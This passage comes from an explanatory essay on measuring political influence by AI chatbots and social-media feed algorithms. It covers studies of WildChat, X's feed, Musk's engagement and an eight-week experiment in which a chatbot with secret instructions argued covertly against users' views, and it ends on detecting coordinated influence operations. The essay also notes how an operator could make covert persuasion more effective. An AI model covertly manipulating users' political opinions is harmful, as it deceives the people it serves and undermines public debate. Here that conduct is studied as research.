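They tested this on WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a website that gave the public access to OpenAI's models. It covers 167,062 users over 12 months, during which the site switched twice to a newer GPT-4 and twice to a newer GPT-3.5. The researchers had the data to test three of these four switches, one for GPT-4 and both for GPT-3.5. Language models extracted the concepts in each conversation and picked out the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The researchers arranged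 all the concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and general subjects near the root. Two closely related concepts share a small branch, while two unrelated ones meet only at the root. The measure of diversity uses the smallest branch that contains both members of a randomly chosen pair:

diversity = 1 − log(average of [size of tree / size of shared branch]) / log(size of tree)

If every pair meets only at the root, the average ratio is 1 and diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, diversity is zero. In a tree of a million concepts, an average ratio of 1,000 gives a diversity of 0.5.

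Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to look for an effect of the updates. They fitted one curve to the weeks before each update and another to the weeks after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly where the curves met. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who uses the site, should not produce a sudden bend on that day.

On the main measure, the trend in the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts bent downwards at all three model updates that could be tested. The result was less secure for the second GPT-3.5 update, where only one of five alternative measures showed a significant fall and one pointed towards a rise. Over the long run, value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in those with GPT-3.5. The researchers then followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, controlling for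 language, time and other characteristics. All six versions of that analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

Like the "delve" study, this design uses known start dates, but it has no unaffected series for comparison. If something else changed on the site in the same week as an update, its effect would be counted as the new model's. The record also covers only 12 months, with a four-month gap in the GPT-4 data, which leaves few placebo dates to test. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

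Later studies of chatbot logs make the feedback loop a less credible explanation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that less active WildChat users explored a wider range of purposes and subjects over time, while the most active showed no significant change. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot did narrow their range, by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied 140,000 sessions and found that people settle into habits of phrasing early on, and that some of these habits shift when the model changes. A bend in the trend at a model update could therefore mean that users were learning how to get good answers from the new version. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion may have found that it answers such questions badly, and their beliefs may not have changed.

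Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to settle the matter, because they could randomly vary their chatbots' behavior and follow users for longer. They also suggest an experiment outsiders could run, in which volunteers install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for a random subset of them.

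## X's feed algorithm: randomised exposure and an effect that did not reverse

Some platforms let users turn an influence on or off, so outsiders can sometimes run an experiment like the one Qiu and colleagues propose without altering the platform themselves. In 2023 the social network X, formerly Twitter, offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use one feed or the other. Turning the algorithm on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back.

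### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

YouGov recruited American members of its panel who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

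This gave the researchers two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, comparing those who switched with those who stayed measures the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed measures the effect of turning it off.

The main outcome was an index of answers about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.04 to 0.21. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.12 SD equals a shift of six percentage points. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

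The table gives the raw percentages for some of the individual measures.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Negative towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
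| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which look similar to each other. However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, so only the comparisons between the first two columns and between the last two are randomised.

National polls would probably have missed an effect of this size. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra cites a Pew estimate that 21 per cent of American adults use X. If all of them moved by six points and nobody else did, national opinion would shift by 1.3 points, less than the standard error of the change between two polls of 1,000 people. The experiment could find the effect with only 1,206 people because the researchers knew who used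 which feed.

### Why turning it off changed so little

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, and a language model labelled the posts. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. News organisations accounted for 11.3 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7 per cent in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27.3 and 21.5 per cent respectively.

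People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. Turning off the algorithm stops its recommendations, but users still follow the accounts they found through it, and the chronological feed shows posts from whatever accounts a user follows. At the end of the seven weeks, the researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants saw or would have seen. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points (60 per cent) higher for people who had been on the algorithm than for those who had not. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

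This looks like lock-in on a small scale. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not turn the algorithm on for anyone and then turn it off again. They inferred persistence from the accounts people followed and from the unchanged views of those who left the algorithmic feed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had not expected the effects to be so one-directional (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). Because the result was a surprise, the lock-in explanation needs a new test. The obvious one is to turn the algorithm on for a group of users, turn it off again, and ask them the same questions throughout.

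The result puts a rough limit on how fast the effect could fade. The estimated effect of turning the algorithm off was 0.017 SD in a conservative direction, and its p-value implies an interval from about 0.03 SD in a liberal direction to 0.06 SD in a conservative one. Suppose the algorithm had already moved its long-term users by 0.12 SD, and that this effect fades at a constant rate once they leave. If they moved back by at most about 0.03 SD in seven weeks, the effect would take at least about four months to halve.

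### What a test by removal can miss

To find out whether something is influencing opinion, it seems natural to take it away and see whether opinion returns to where it was. But a test of this kind measures only the part of the effect that disappears while the test is running:

change after removal = −(effect so far) × (share that fades during the test)

The result is zero both if the influence never worked and if it worked but its effect has not yet faded. If the effect of X's algorithm took a year to halve, only 9 per cent of it, or 0.01 SD, would fade in seven weeks. Detecting that would take more than 60,000 participants.

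This matters for the best-known evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Other experiments in the same project reduced posts from like-minded sources or reshared posts, and the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports that these did not change attitudes either. All of these experiments removed or reduced part of the feed for people who were already using the platform.

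The X result does not show that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's opinions. The platforms differ, and Facebook's algorithm may have had no political effect to reverse. But the 2020 experiment cannot distinguish no effect from a lasting one. A company accused of slanting its product could easily cite a similar result in its defence.

Experiments in which people leave a platform give some support to the followed-accounts explanation, because leaving removes those accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their time and where they get their news, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of the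 accounts they had followed.

### How strong the evidence is

The group that turned the algorithm on was small, and the interval around the effect runs from about two to ten percentage points on an evenly divided question. Using a single index avoids selecting the few questions that happened to move, and chance alone would produce an effect this large only about four times in 1,000. If turning the algorithm off reversed the effect of turning it on, the two estimates would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, about three standard errors from zero, so the difference between the two switches is also unlikely to be due to chance.

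Using the chronological feed takes an active choice, and the people who had made it were slightly older than other participants, more often had a degree and relied on X more for news. These differences do not bias the estimated effect of turning the algorithm on for these users, because the researchers assigned them to feeds at random. They could explain why turning the algorithm on had such a different effect from turning it off, since each change was tested on a different group. The gap between the effects remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, but they could not rule out that it came from traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

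Many of the chronological users had probably seen the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default. If exposure has lasting effects, some of them should already have had those effects when the experiment began. The 0.12 SD would then measure the effect of renewed exposure, or of an algorithm that had changed since they last used it. A cleaner test would start with people who had just opened an account.

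Seven weeks is also too short to show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or fades over years. The sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably, but Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the effect, with Democrats barely moving. The effect is probably smaller for people who use X less often. X has since built its own language model, Grok, into the ranking of posts, so the 2023 algorithm no longer exists.

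The experiment shows that the feed moved opinion, but not that anyone intended it to. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in this setting happened to be more conservative content. A study from before Musk bought the company supports that reading. It found in 2022 that Twitter amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries, as Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes.

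### A jump in engagement, seen from outside

Researchers usually suspect a change to an algorithm only after it has happened, when it is too late to randomise who is exposed to it. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) had to use public engagement counts to study the account of Elon Musk, X's owner, who endorsed Trump for president on 13 July 2024. They compared engagement on Musk's posts from January to October 2024 with engagement on posts from other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris.

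Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, describes how they first used CUSUM to find the date on which engagement changed. The constructed polling example used CUSUM to raise an alarm as new data arrived. Applied to a finished record, the method typically adds up how far each day was above or below the average for the whole period:

running total = previous total + (day's views − average views)

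Suppose an account gets 4 million views a day for 100 days and then 6 million a day for another 100. The average is 5 million, so a running total of each day's difference from the average falls by 1 million a day until day 100 and then climbs back to zero. The lowest point marks the change. For Musk's account, the change came on 13 July.

They then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison accounts' growth from Musk's. The last column below shows, as a ratio, how much more engagement Musk's account gained than it would have at the comparison accounts' growth rate.

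| | Musk's account | Other accounts | Musk relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

Iyer reports the extra gain in views as about 6.4 million. That figure partly reflects how large Musk's account already was. Before the change, his average was 4.43 million views higher than the other accounts'. If views had grown by 57 per cent for every account, that gap would have widened by 2.5 million without any special treatment.

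The larger problem is that a gunman tried to kill Trump on the same day, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. *Sympathy over Polarization* (2025), a study of election posts, found that the shooting became by far the most discussed topic. The comparison accounts help to remove the general rise in interest, but not the extra attention Musk got for endorsing Trump. An unchanged algorithm that favours popular posts would then have shown his posts to more people. That would produce much the same public counts as an engineer deliberately boosting his account that evening.

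In the second part of the study, Graham and Andrejevic compared 56,184 posts from popular Republican and Democratic accounts. Engagement for these accounts changed on 14 July, as would be expected after a major news event the day before. Republican accounts gained about 952,000 more views, but retweets did not differ significantly by party. The researchers acknowledge that nobody without access to X's internal workings can be sure whether the company changed its algorithm.

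There was a precedent in 2023, when Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl outperformed one of his own. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared algorithmic and chronological timelines for the same users and found that the algorithm amplified Musk more than any other account, by a wide margin. Repeating that comparison just before and after 13 July would have shown whether the algorithm's treatment of Musk's posts changed, but not whether someone had altered the algorithm or it was responding to the posts' new popularity.

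X's published code would not settle such a question either. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the timeline that users see. They found 13 places where the working system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not publish. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

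### Measuring an effect in years of ordinary change

Another study on X worked without the company's help by changing the feed in users' own browsers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, a browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and the other added more of them.

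Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds had not changed, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues put these effects in context by comparing them with the long-term growth of partisan hostility in America:

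years of ordinary change = effect / ordinary change per year

They equated the two effects with 3 and 3.6 years of ordinary change, which implies a baseline of about 0.7 degrees a year. The estimate for the warming effect is uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval, 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, corresponds at that rate to anything from about two months to nearly six years of ordinary change.

Comparing an effect with historical change makes its size easier to grasp, but the result depends on the baseline. The effect of turning on X's algorithm, about six points, would equal 25 years of change for the median attitude in Rosenfeld's study of the General Social Survey, but less than four years at the pace of change in attitudes to same-sex marriage. There is no long record for a question as new as whether prosecutors should investigate Trump. A baseline can also be wrong. Part of the recorded rise in partisan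 hostility is an artefact of the main American election survey's partial move to online interviewing. If the true rise was slower, the effects measured against it equal more years of change than the researchers calculated.

Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted, although calling the effect "three years of change" can also suggest that they do. The final survey took place the day after the experiment. By then, the changes in anger and sadness that participants had reported while scrolling were no longer detectable.

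### A group that never gets the algorithm

Tucker and Allen (2025) note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experiments on a platform's features usually need its cooperation, which is rare, and that later changes to the platform may make the findings obsolete. A permanent control group would address the second problem. The platform would assign a small random share of users to a feed without the algorithm, and researchers would regularly ask them and a random sample of other users the same questions.

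News that affects both groups would cancel out, as in the comparison of regions in the constructed example. If that example's push of two points a year acted only through the algorithm, monthly surveys of 1,000 people in each group would detect it in about 21 months instead of 41, and surveys of 10,000 in each would detect it in about ten months. Analysts would not need to know when the push began or assume anything about the natural trend.

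The platform would have to assign people when they open their accounts. After that, they would already have followed accounts the algorithm had shown them, and the comparison would become another test by removal. It would also have to keep them in the same group for years, record which version of the algorithm everyone else was using, and let researchers contact both groups. For a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations in one survey, researchers would need about

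16 / d² people in each group

That is about 1,100 respondents for an effect as large as the one on X, and 40,000 for an effect of 0.02 SD. The groups would have to include many more people than that, because most people ignore survey invitations.

If the platform itself is suspected of shifting opinion, someone outside the company should make the random assignment and check that the company follows it. Otherwise the company could slant both feeds in the same way. Even if the company didn't tamper with the control group, researchers would miss a campaign by fake accounts that reached both groups equally. As with other unexposed groups, they would also underestimate an influence that spread to the control group through conversation.

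The European Union's Digital Services Act gives such a group some of what it would need. Bekavac and Mayer write that the law's strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires these platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. But people choose whether to use that feed, so its users, like X's chronological users, are not a random group. Article 40(4) gives approved researchers access to non-public data they need to assess systemic risks, which include harm to elections and civic debate. That could cover records of who saw what, and perhaps the results of randomised tests a platform has already run. But Article 40(4) does not let researchers make a platform run a new experiment, and a platform's records do not contain its users' opinions on Ukraine or immigration.

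Researchers could instead pay new users to stay on the feed that Article 38 guarantees, much as Gauthier and colleagues offered existing users $2.50 each to keep to an assigned feed for seven weeks and return for the final survey. At that rate, paying 2,200 people for six years would cost about $245,000, which a research programme could afford. Keeping them would be harder, because about a fifth of the participants in that study dropped out within seven weeks. If people kept leaving at that rate, only about a fifth would remain after a year. A control group run by the platform would lose far fewer people, because its members would not have to do anything to stay in it.

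## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

Chatbots are easier to experiment on than feeds because researchers can build their own and decide from the first day who gets which version. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this to test something close to the slanted chatbot in country B.

The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without those instructions. The third did too, then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

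Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla equate these effects with 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The conversion is rough, since the effects would be 1.7 and 18 points on an evenly divided question.

The covert effect may also have been zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a plain comparison between them would have a standard error of 0.044 SD, which is larger than the effect. The researchers could reduce that error by adjusting for people's earlier views, which the chatbot needed to know to argue against them. If earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.026 SD and the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.09. That range would exclude 0.12 SD, the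 estimated effect of turning on X's feed algorithm, but include zero, so the experiment is better at ruling out a large effect than at establishing a small one.

### How many people it takes to see 0.034 SD

Under the rule for sizing a control group on X, a plain comparison would need about 13,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.034 SD. The groups must be this large because people differ from one another far more than the chatbot changes them.

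Asking the same people beforehand removes much of that variation. Researchers use each person's first answer to predict the second, then compare how far the groups ended up from their predictions. If r is the correlation between the two answers, the first answer accounts for a share r² of the variation in the second. For an effect of d SD, the rule (with its 16 given more precisely as 15.7) becomes

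people per group = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

| Correlation between the two answers | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 13,600 |
| 0.5 | 10,200 |
| 0.7 | 6,900 |
| 0.8 | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 2,600 |
| 0.95 | 1,300 |

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used people's earlier attitudes in this way and averaged three questions on each issue. Averaging cancels some of the noise in single answers, which raises the correlation. But their participants answered again after conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes. Over eight weeks, people's views have more time to change for unrelated reasons, which lowers the correlation, and over several years it would probably fall further.

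A monitor with only national polls would find a shift much harder to detect. It would need about 39,000 respondents in each of two polls to detect a one-point shift with the same reliability. Even without the chatbot, opinion that wanders as in the constructed polling example typically moves about 0.7 points in eight weeks.

### Why one conversation did more than eight weeks

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla offer a reassuring explanation. A chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument, so experiments that assign people to have one probably overstate the danger to democracies. An earlier paper that Kalla co-wrote, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, takes two steps from the political scientist John Zaller: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. The average effect is then

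average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

If only a quarter of the covert group ever brought up the policy, an average shift of 0.034 SD would mean a shift of 0.14 SD among those who did. If everyone brought it up, the chatbot's arguments were weak. An operator would find the first possibility more encouraging, because they could reach more people by picking an issue that users often ask about. They could also have the chatbot raise the subject itself, though someone would be more likely to notice.

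Secrecy alone probably does not explain the gap between the covert and open effects. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. The study could have missed a difference of a few points, and its result may not apply to opinions about economic policy. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and the AI still moved them by about 14 points.

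The amount of argument seems to matter more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI systems to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems became 4.2 points less persuasive. The chatbots in *Just the Facts* did much worse when they had to persuade without evidence or counterarguments. A covert chatbot that waits for the topic to come up has fewer chances to present either. A chatbot with no instructions to persuade may have even less effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found no detectable effect from conversations with models that weren't told to take a side, though models explicitly told to argue for one did change people's answers.

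Timing may also explain some of the gap. The open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had little time to fade before the final measurement, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then.

### Whether the points would add up

The worrying interpretation is that the shift would continue, since a real operator would not stop after eight weeks. If every eight weeks added another point and none of it faded, opinion would move 6.5 points a year, more than three times as fast as in country B. The experiment lasted only eight weeks, so it could not show whether that would happen.

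Earlier studies of single conversations show that much of the effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again five to ten months later, most of them after about ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14 per cent of the original. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

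If each eight-week period adds one point and a share k of any earlier gain survives to the next period, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which can never exceed 1 / (1 − k). If k is 0.7, for example, the total levels off at about 3.3 points however long the campaign runs. The table applies several assumptions about fading to the one-point estimate.

| How each gain fades | Total after one year | Afterwards |
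|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.5 points | Grows by 6.5 points a year |
| At a steady rate, with 14% left after ten months | 3.0 points | Levels off at 3.3 points |
| At a steady rate, with 39% left after one month | 1.2 points | Stays at 1.2 points |
| 86% goes within eight weeks and 14% never fades | 1.8 points | Grows by 0.9 points a year |

A steady rate of fading does not fit both studies. An effect that lost 61 per cent of its size every month would have almost vanished after ten months, but some of it remained. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of an effect fades quickly and a small part lasts, which is closest to the last row. The lasting part could be about 3 to 26 per cent, which would mean growth of 0.2 to 1.7 points a year. Nobody has followed people long enough to know whether it is permanent.

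The most alarming push assumed here, 6.5 points a year, would also be the easiest to detect. In the constructed example, it would stand out after about nine months of ordinary monthly polls, while a push of one point a year would take 12 years to stand out. Yet the slower push could decide a close referendum after a decade.

A longer experiment could test the first row with a small sample. If 0.034 SD accumulated every eight weeks without fading, the total after a year would be 0.22 SD, and even a plain comparison would need only about 320 people in each group. Researchers could then switch half of the covert group to the unmodified chatbot and keep asking both halves the same questions to measure how much of the effect lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues also list repeated conversations as an open question. Repetition might reinforce an effect, but users might get bored with arguments they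 have already heard.

### Arguing against both sides at once

The chatbot in the experiment opposed whatever each user already believed, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. The 0.034 SD measures movement towards the chatbot's side of each argument. In the population's average answer, most of that movement would cancel out. If both camps move by the same amount,

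change in support = movement × (share opposed − share in favour)

If each camp moved one point toward the other and the population were evenly divided, average support would not change. If 60 per cent had been in favour, it would fall by 0.2 points. A pollster tracking the average would see almost no change, although the two camps would be slightly closer together.

Growing agreement is a poor warning sign, however, in real surveys as well as in simulations like Nasim and Fay's, because answers can appear to converge even when people's views are stable. Someone who gives an unusually extreme answer one month, perhaps because of a story in that day's news, tends to give a milder one the next. The researchers can use the group with the unmodified chatbot to subtract this effect, but a pollster without such a group could mistake it for persuasion.

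An operator with a goal would push everyone in the same direction, so the shifts would add up in the average instead of cancelling out. The total could still be small, because people who already agree can't be converted. Suppose half the population opposes a policy, half of all adults use the slanted chatbot, and it wins over one in a hundred of the opponents who use it. Support would rise by a quarter of a point in eight weeks. If the effect didn't fade, that would be about 1.6 points a year, close to the push in country B, and it would take about four and a half years to detect with perfect polls. The experiment does not show whether the chatbot would also strengthen the views of people who already agreed with it, which might make them more likely to vote.

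If the chatbot pushes opinion in one direction, support should rise faster among opponents who use it than among similar opponents who do not. People choose their own chatbots, however, which weakens the comparison.

### The persuasion missing from elections

The small covert effect is now part of a wider debate about why AI persuades people so well in experiments but seems to matter so little elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people.

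Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that nothing comparable has happened outside such studies. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending and lost badly. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7 per cent replied. The covert influence operations that OpenAI has exposed mostly failed to attract a real audience. Tadepalli calls experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the volunteers have agreed to pay attention and may not hold their views very strongly.

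Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving would look much larger if only the cost of the conversations were counted.

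Linch (2026) is less certain in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch finds it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive current systems are, and guesses that they fall between an average person and an average professional. In making that guess, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects in the world than to the experiments. Linch also allows for exceptions, such as covert AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum that seem to have changed more minds than nearly all human users.

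The texting example shows how the results from the experiments and the elections can both be correct. If everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, as people did after the open conversation, support among all the voters the campaign texted would have risen by less than 0.4 points. That estimate is too high because only 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Some of the texting may not have been meant to persuade. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns were using the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their minds.

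Tadepalli considers the polls the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had won Republicans votes late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. Suppose polls typically miss by 3.5 points, as they did in the American state races that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues studied. Polls would then be about 1,500 times as likely to underestimate Democrats by four points if AI had no effect as if it had won Republicans ten late points, but only 1.4 times as likely as if it had won them one. Averaging several races should make the typical miss smaller, but even with a typical miss of two points, the 1.4 rises only to about three.

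This test would also miss a slow campaign, because voters who changed their minds a year before the election would already have told pollsters, and the final polls would have counted them correctly. Most of the money was spent on advertisements made with the help of AI, which have little in common with the long conversations in the experiments. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out manipulation of a platform's recommendations, which is how X's algorithm moved opinion.

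Failing to find an effect is evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found one. Two polls of 1,000 people have about a 7 per cent chance of showing a statistically significant change when support has moved by one point, and a 5 per cent chance when it has not moved, so finding no significant change is very weak evidence that opinion stayed the same. The eight-week experiment deserves far more weight, because it would very probably have detected an effect as large as the one on X. Chatbot companies could reduce the remaining uncertainty without running an experiment by publishing how often their users bring up particular political issues.

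## Twenty-six influence operations: when coordinated accounts can be detected

Chatbot conversations are private, but anyone who runs fake accounts on a social network has to act in public. Investigators can search the record of those actions for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Unlike a poll, this search can show whether the accounts pushing a view are working together.

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculated how large a group must be, and how closely its members must act together, before any method can detect it. They then compared their results with 26 known influence operations on Twitter.

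### Why clustering always finds a group

A coordination network is a graph that connects accounts whose actions are unusually similar or close in time. To build one, researchers choose a type of action, such as sharing a web link, and connect any two accounts that shared the same one. The connection can be stronger if the accounts did this often or within minutes of each other. Iannucci and colleagues used seven types of action. They connected accounts that used the same hashtag, link or mention, replied to the same post or the same author, or reposted the same post or the same author. Each type produces a separate network, which they call a layer.

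Researchers then usually run a clustering algorithm, which divides the network into groups whose members have more or stronger lines to one another than to everyone else. But these algorithms return groups for any network. If coin tosses decided which pairs among 1,000 accounts had lines between them, a few accounts would by chance have more lines among themselves, and the algorithm would group them. Modularity, a common measure of how cleanly a network divides into groups, can be high even for random networks.

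Independent people also act alike. They share a news story soon after it appears, they are awake at the same hours, and some post so often that they are bound to coincide with somebody. A group of accounts that act alike is evidence of coordination only if independent accounts would seldom produce a similar group. To judge that, researchers need a null model, a statistical description of what the data would look like if nobody were coordinating.

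### From two accounts to a score

Iannucci and colleagues begin with pairs. Suppose two accounts both shared a link. The researchers measure how long after one account's action the other acted, and average these intervals if there are several. A computer then redraws the times of the actions 100 times according to the null model, without changing which accounts shared the link. If r of the redrawn versions have an average interval as short as the real one or shorter, then

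p = (r + 1) / 101

With r = 4, p is about 0.05, so independent accounts would be this close together about one time in 20. If two accounts share several items, the p-values can be combined with Fisher's method, a standard formula. Three shared links with p-values of 0.1 each, none remarkable alone, combine to about 0.03.

The next step turns each p-value into a score:

score = −ln(p) − 1

A p-value of 0.5 gives a score of −0.3, 0.05 gives 2.0 and 0.01 gives 3.6. Scores for independent pairs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Pairs that never acted on the same item get a score of zero.

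The scores can be arranged in a table with one row and one column for each of n accounts. If k of the accounts are coordinating and are listed first, their scores with each other form a block of higher scores in the top left corner. Investigators do not know which accounts to list first, so these higher scores are scattered across the table. Statisticians call finding them the planted submatrix problem, and had worked out much of the mathematics before anyone applied it to social media.

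The signal strength, μ, is the average score of the pairs inside the coordinating group. It is zero if they look no more synchronised than strangers. In the model that Iannucci and colleagues use, the share of the group's pairs with a p-value below 0.05 is

0.05^(1 / (1 + μ))

That is 5 per cent when μ is zero, about 10 per cent when μ is 0.31 and about 23 per cent when μ is 1.01.

### Impossible, hard and easy

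A population of 10,000 accounts, 100 of them coordinating, contains about 50 million pairs, of which only 4,950 lie inside the group. If μ is 1, about 1,100 of the group's pairs have a p-value below 0.05, but so do 2.5 million other pairs by chance. Monitoring many polls causes the same problem of false alarms on a much smaller scale. The only clue is that the group's high scores all involve the same 100 accounts.

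One could look for that clue by adding up the scores inside every possible group of 100 accounts and picking the highest total. There are about 10²⁴² such groups, far too many for any computer to check. Even with unlimited computing power, some innocent group would have a high total by luck. That sets a limit on every possible method:

no test is reliable if μ is below the smaller of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)) and √2 × n / k²

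In the example, this limit is about 0.31. Below it, the chances of a false alarm and of missing a real group add up to at least 34 per cent, whatever test the investigators use. (Deciding by coin toss would give a total of 100 per cent.) Iannucci and colleagues call detection impossible in this range.

Tests that a computer can finish need a stronger signal. The simplest adds up every score in the table. With nobody coordinating, that total has an SD of about 7,070, and the group adds 4,950 × μ, so its contribution equals one SD when μ is 1.43. A better test for groups of this size uses the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that rises when the same accounts keep scoring highly with one another. Taking whichever of the two tests needs the weaker signal,

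fast tests succeed if μ is above the smaller of √n / (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

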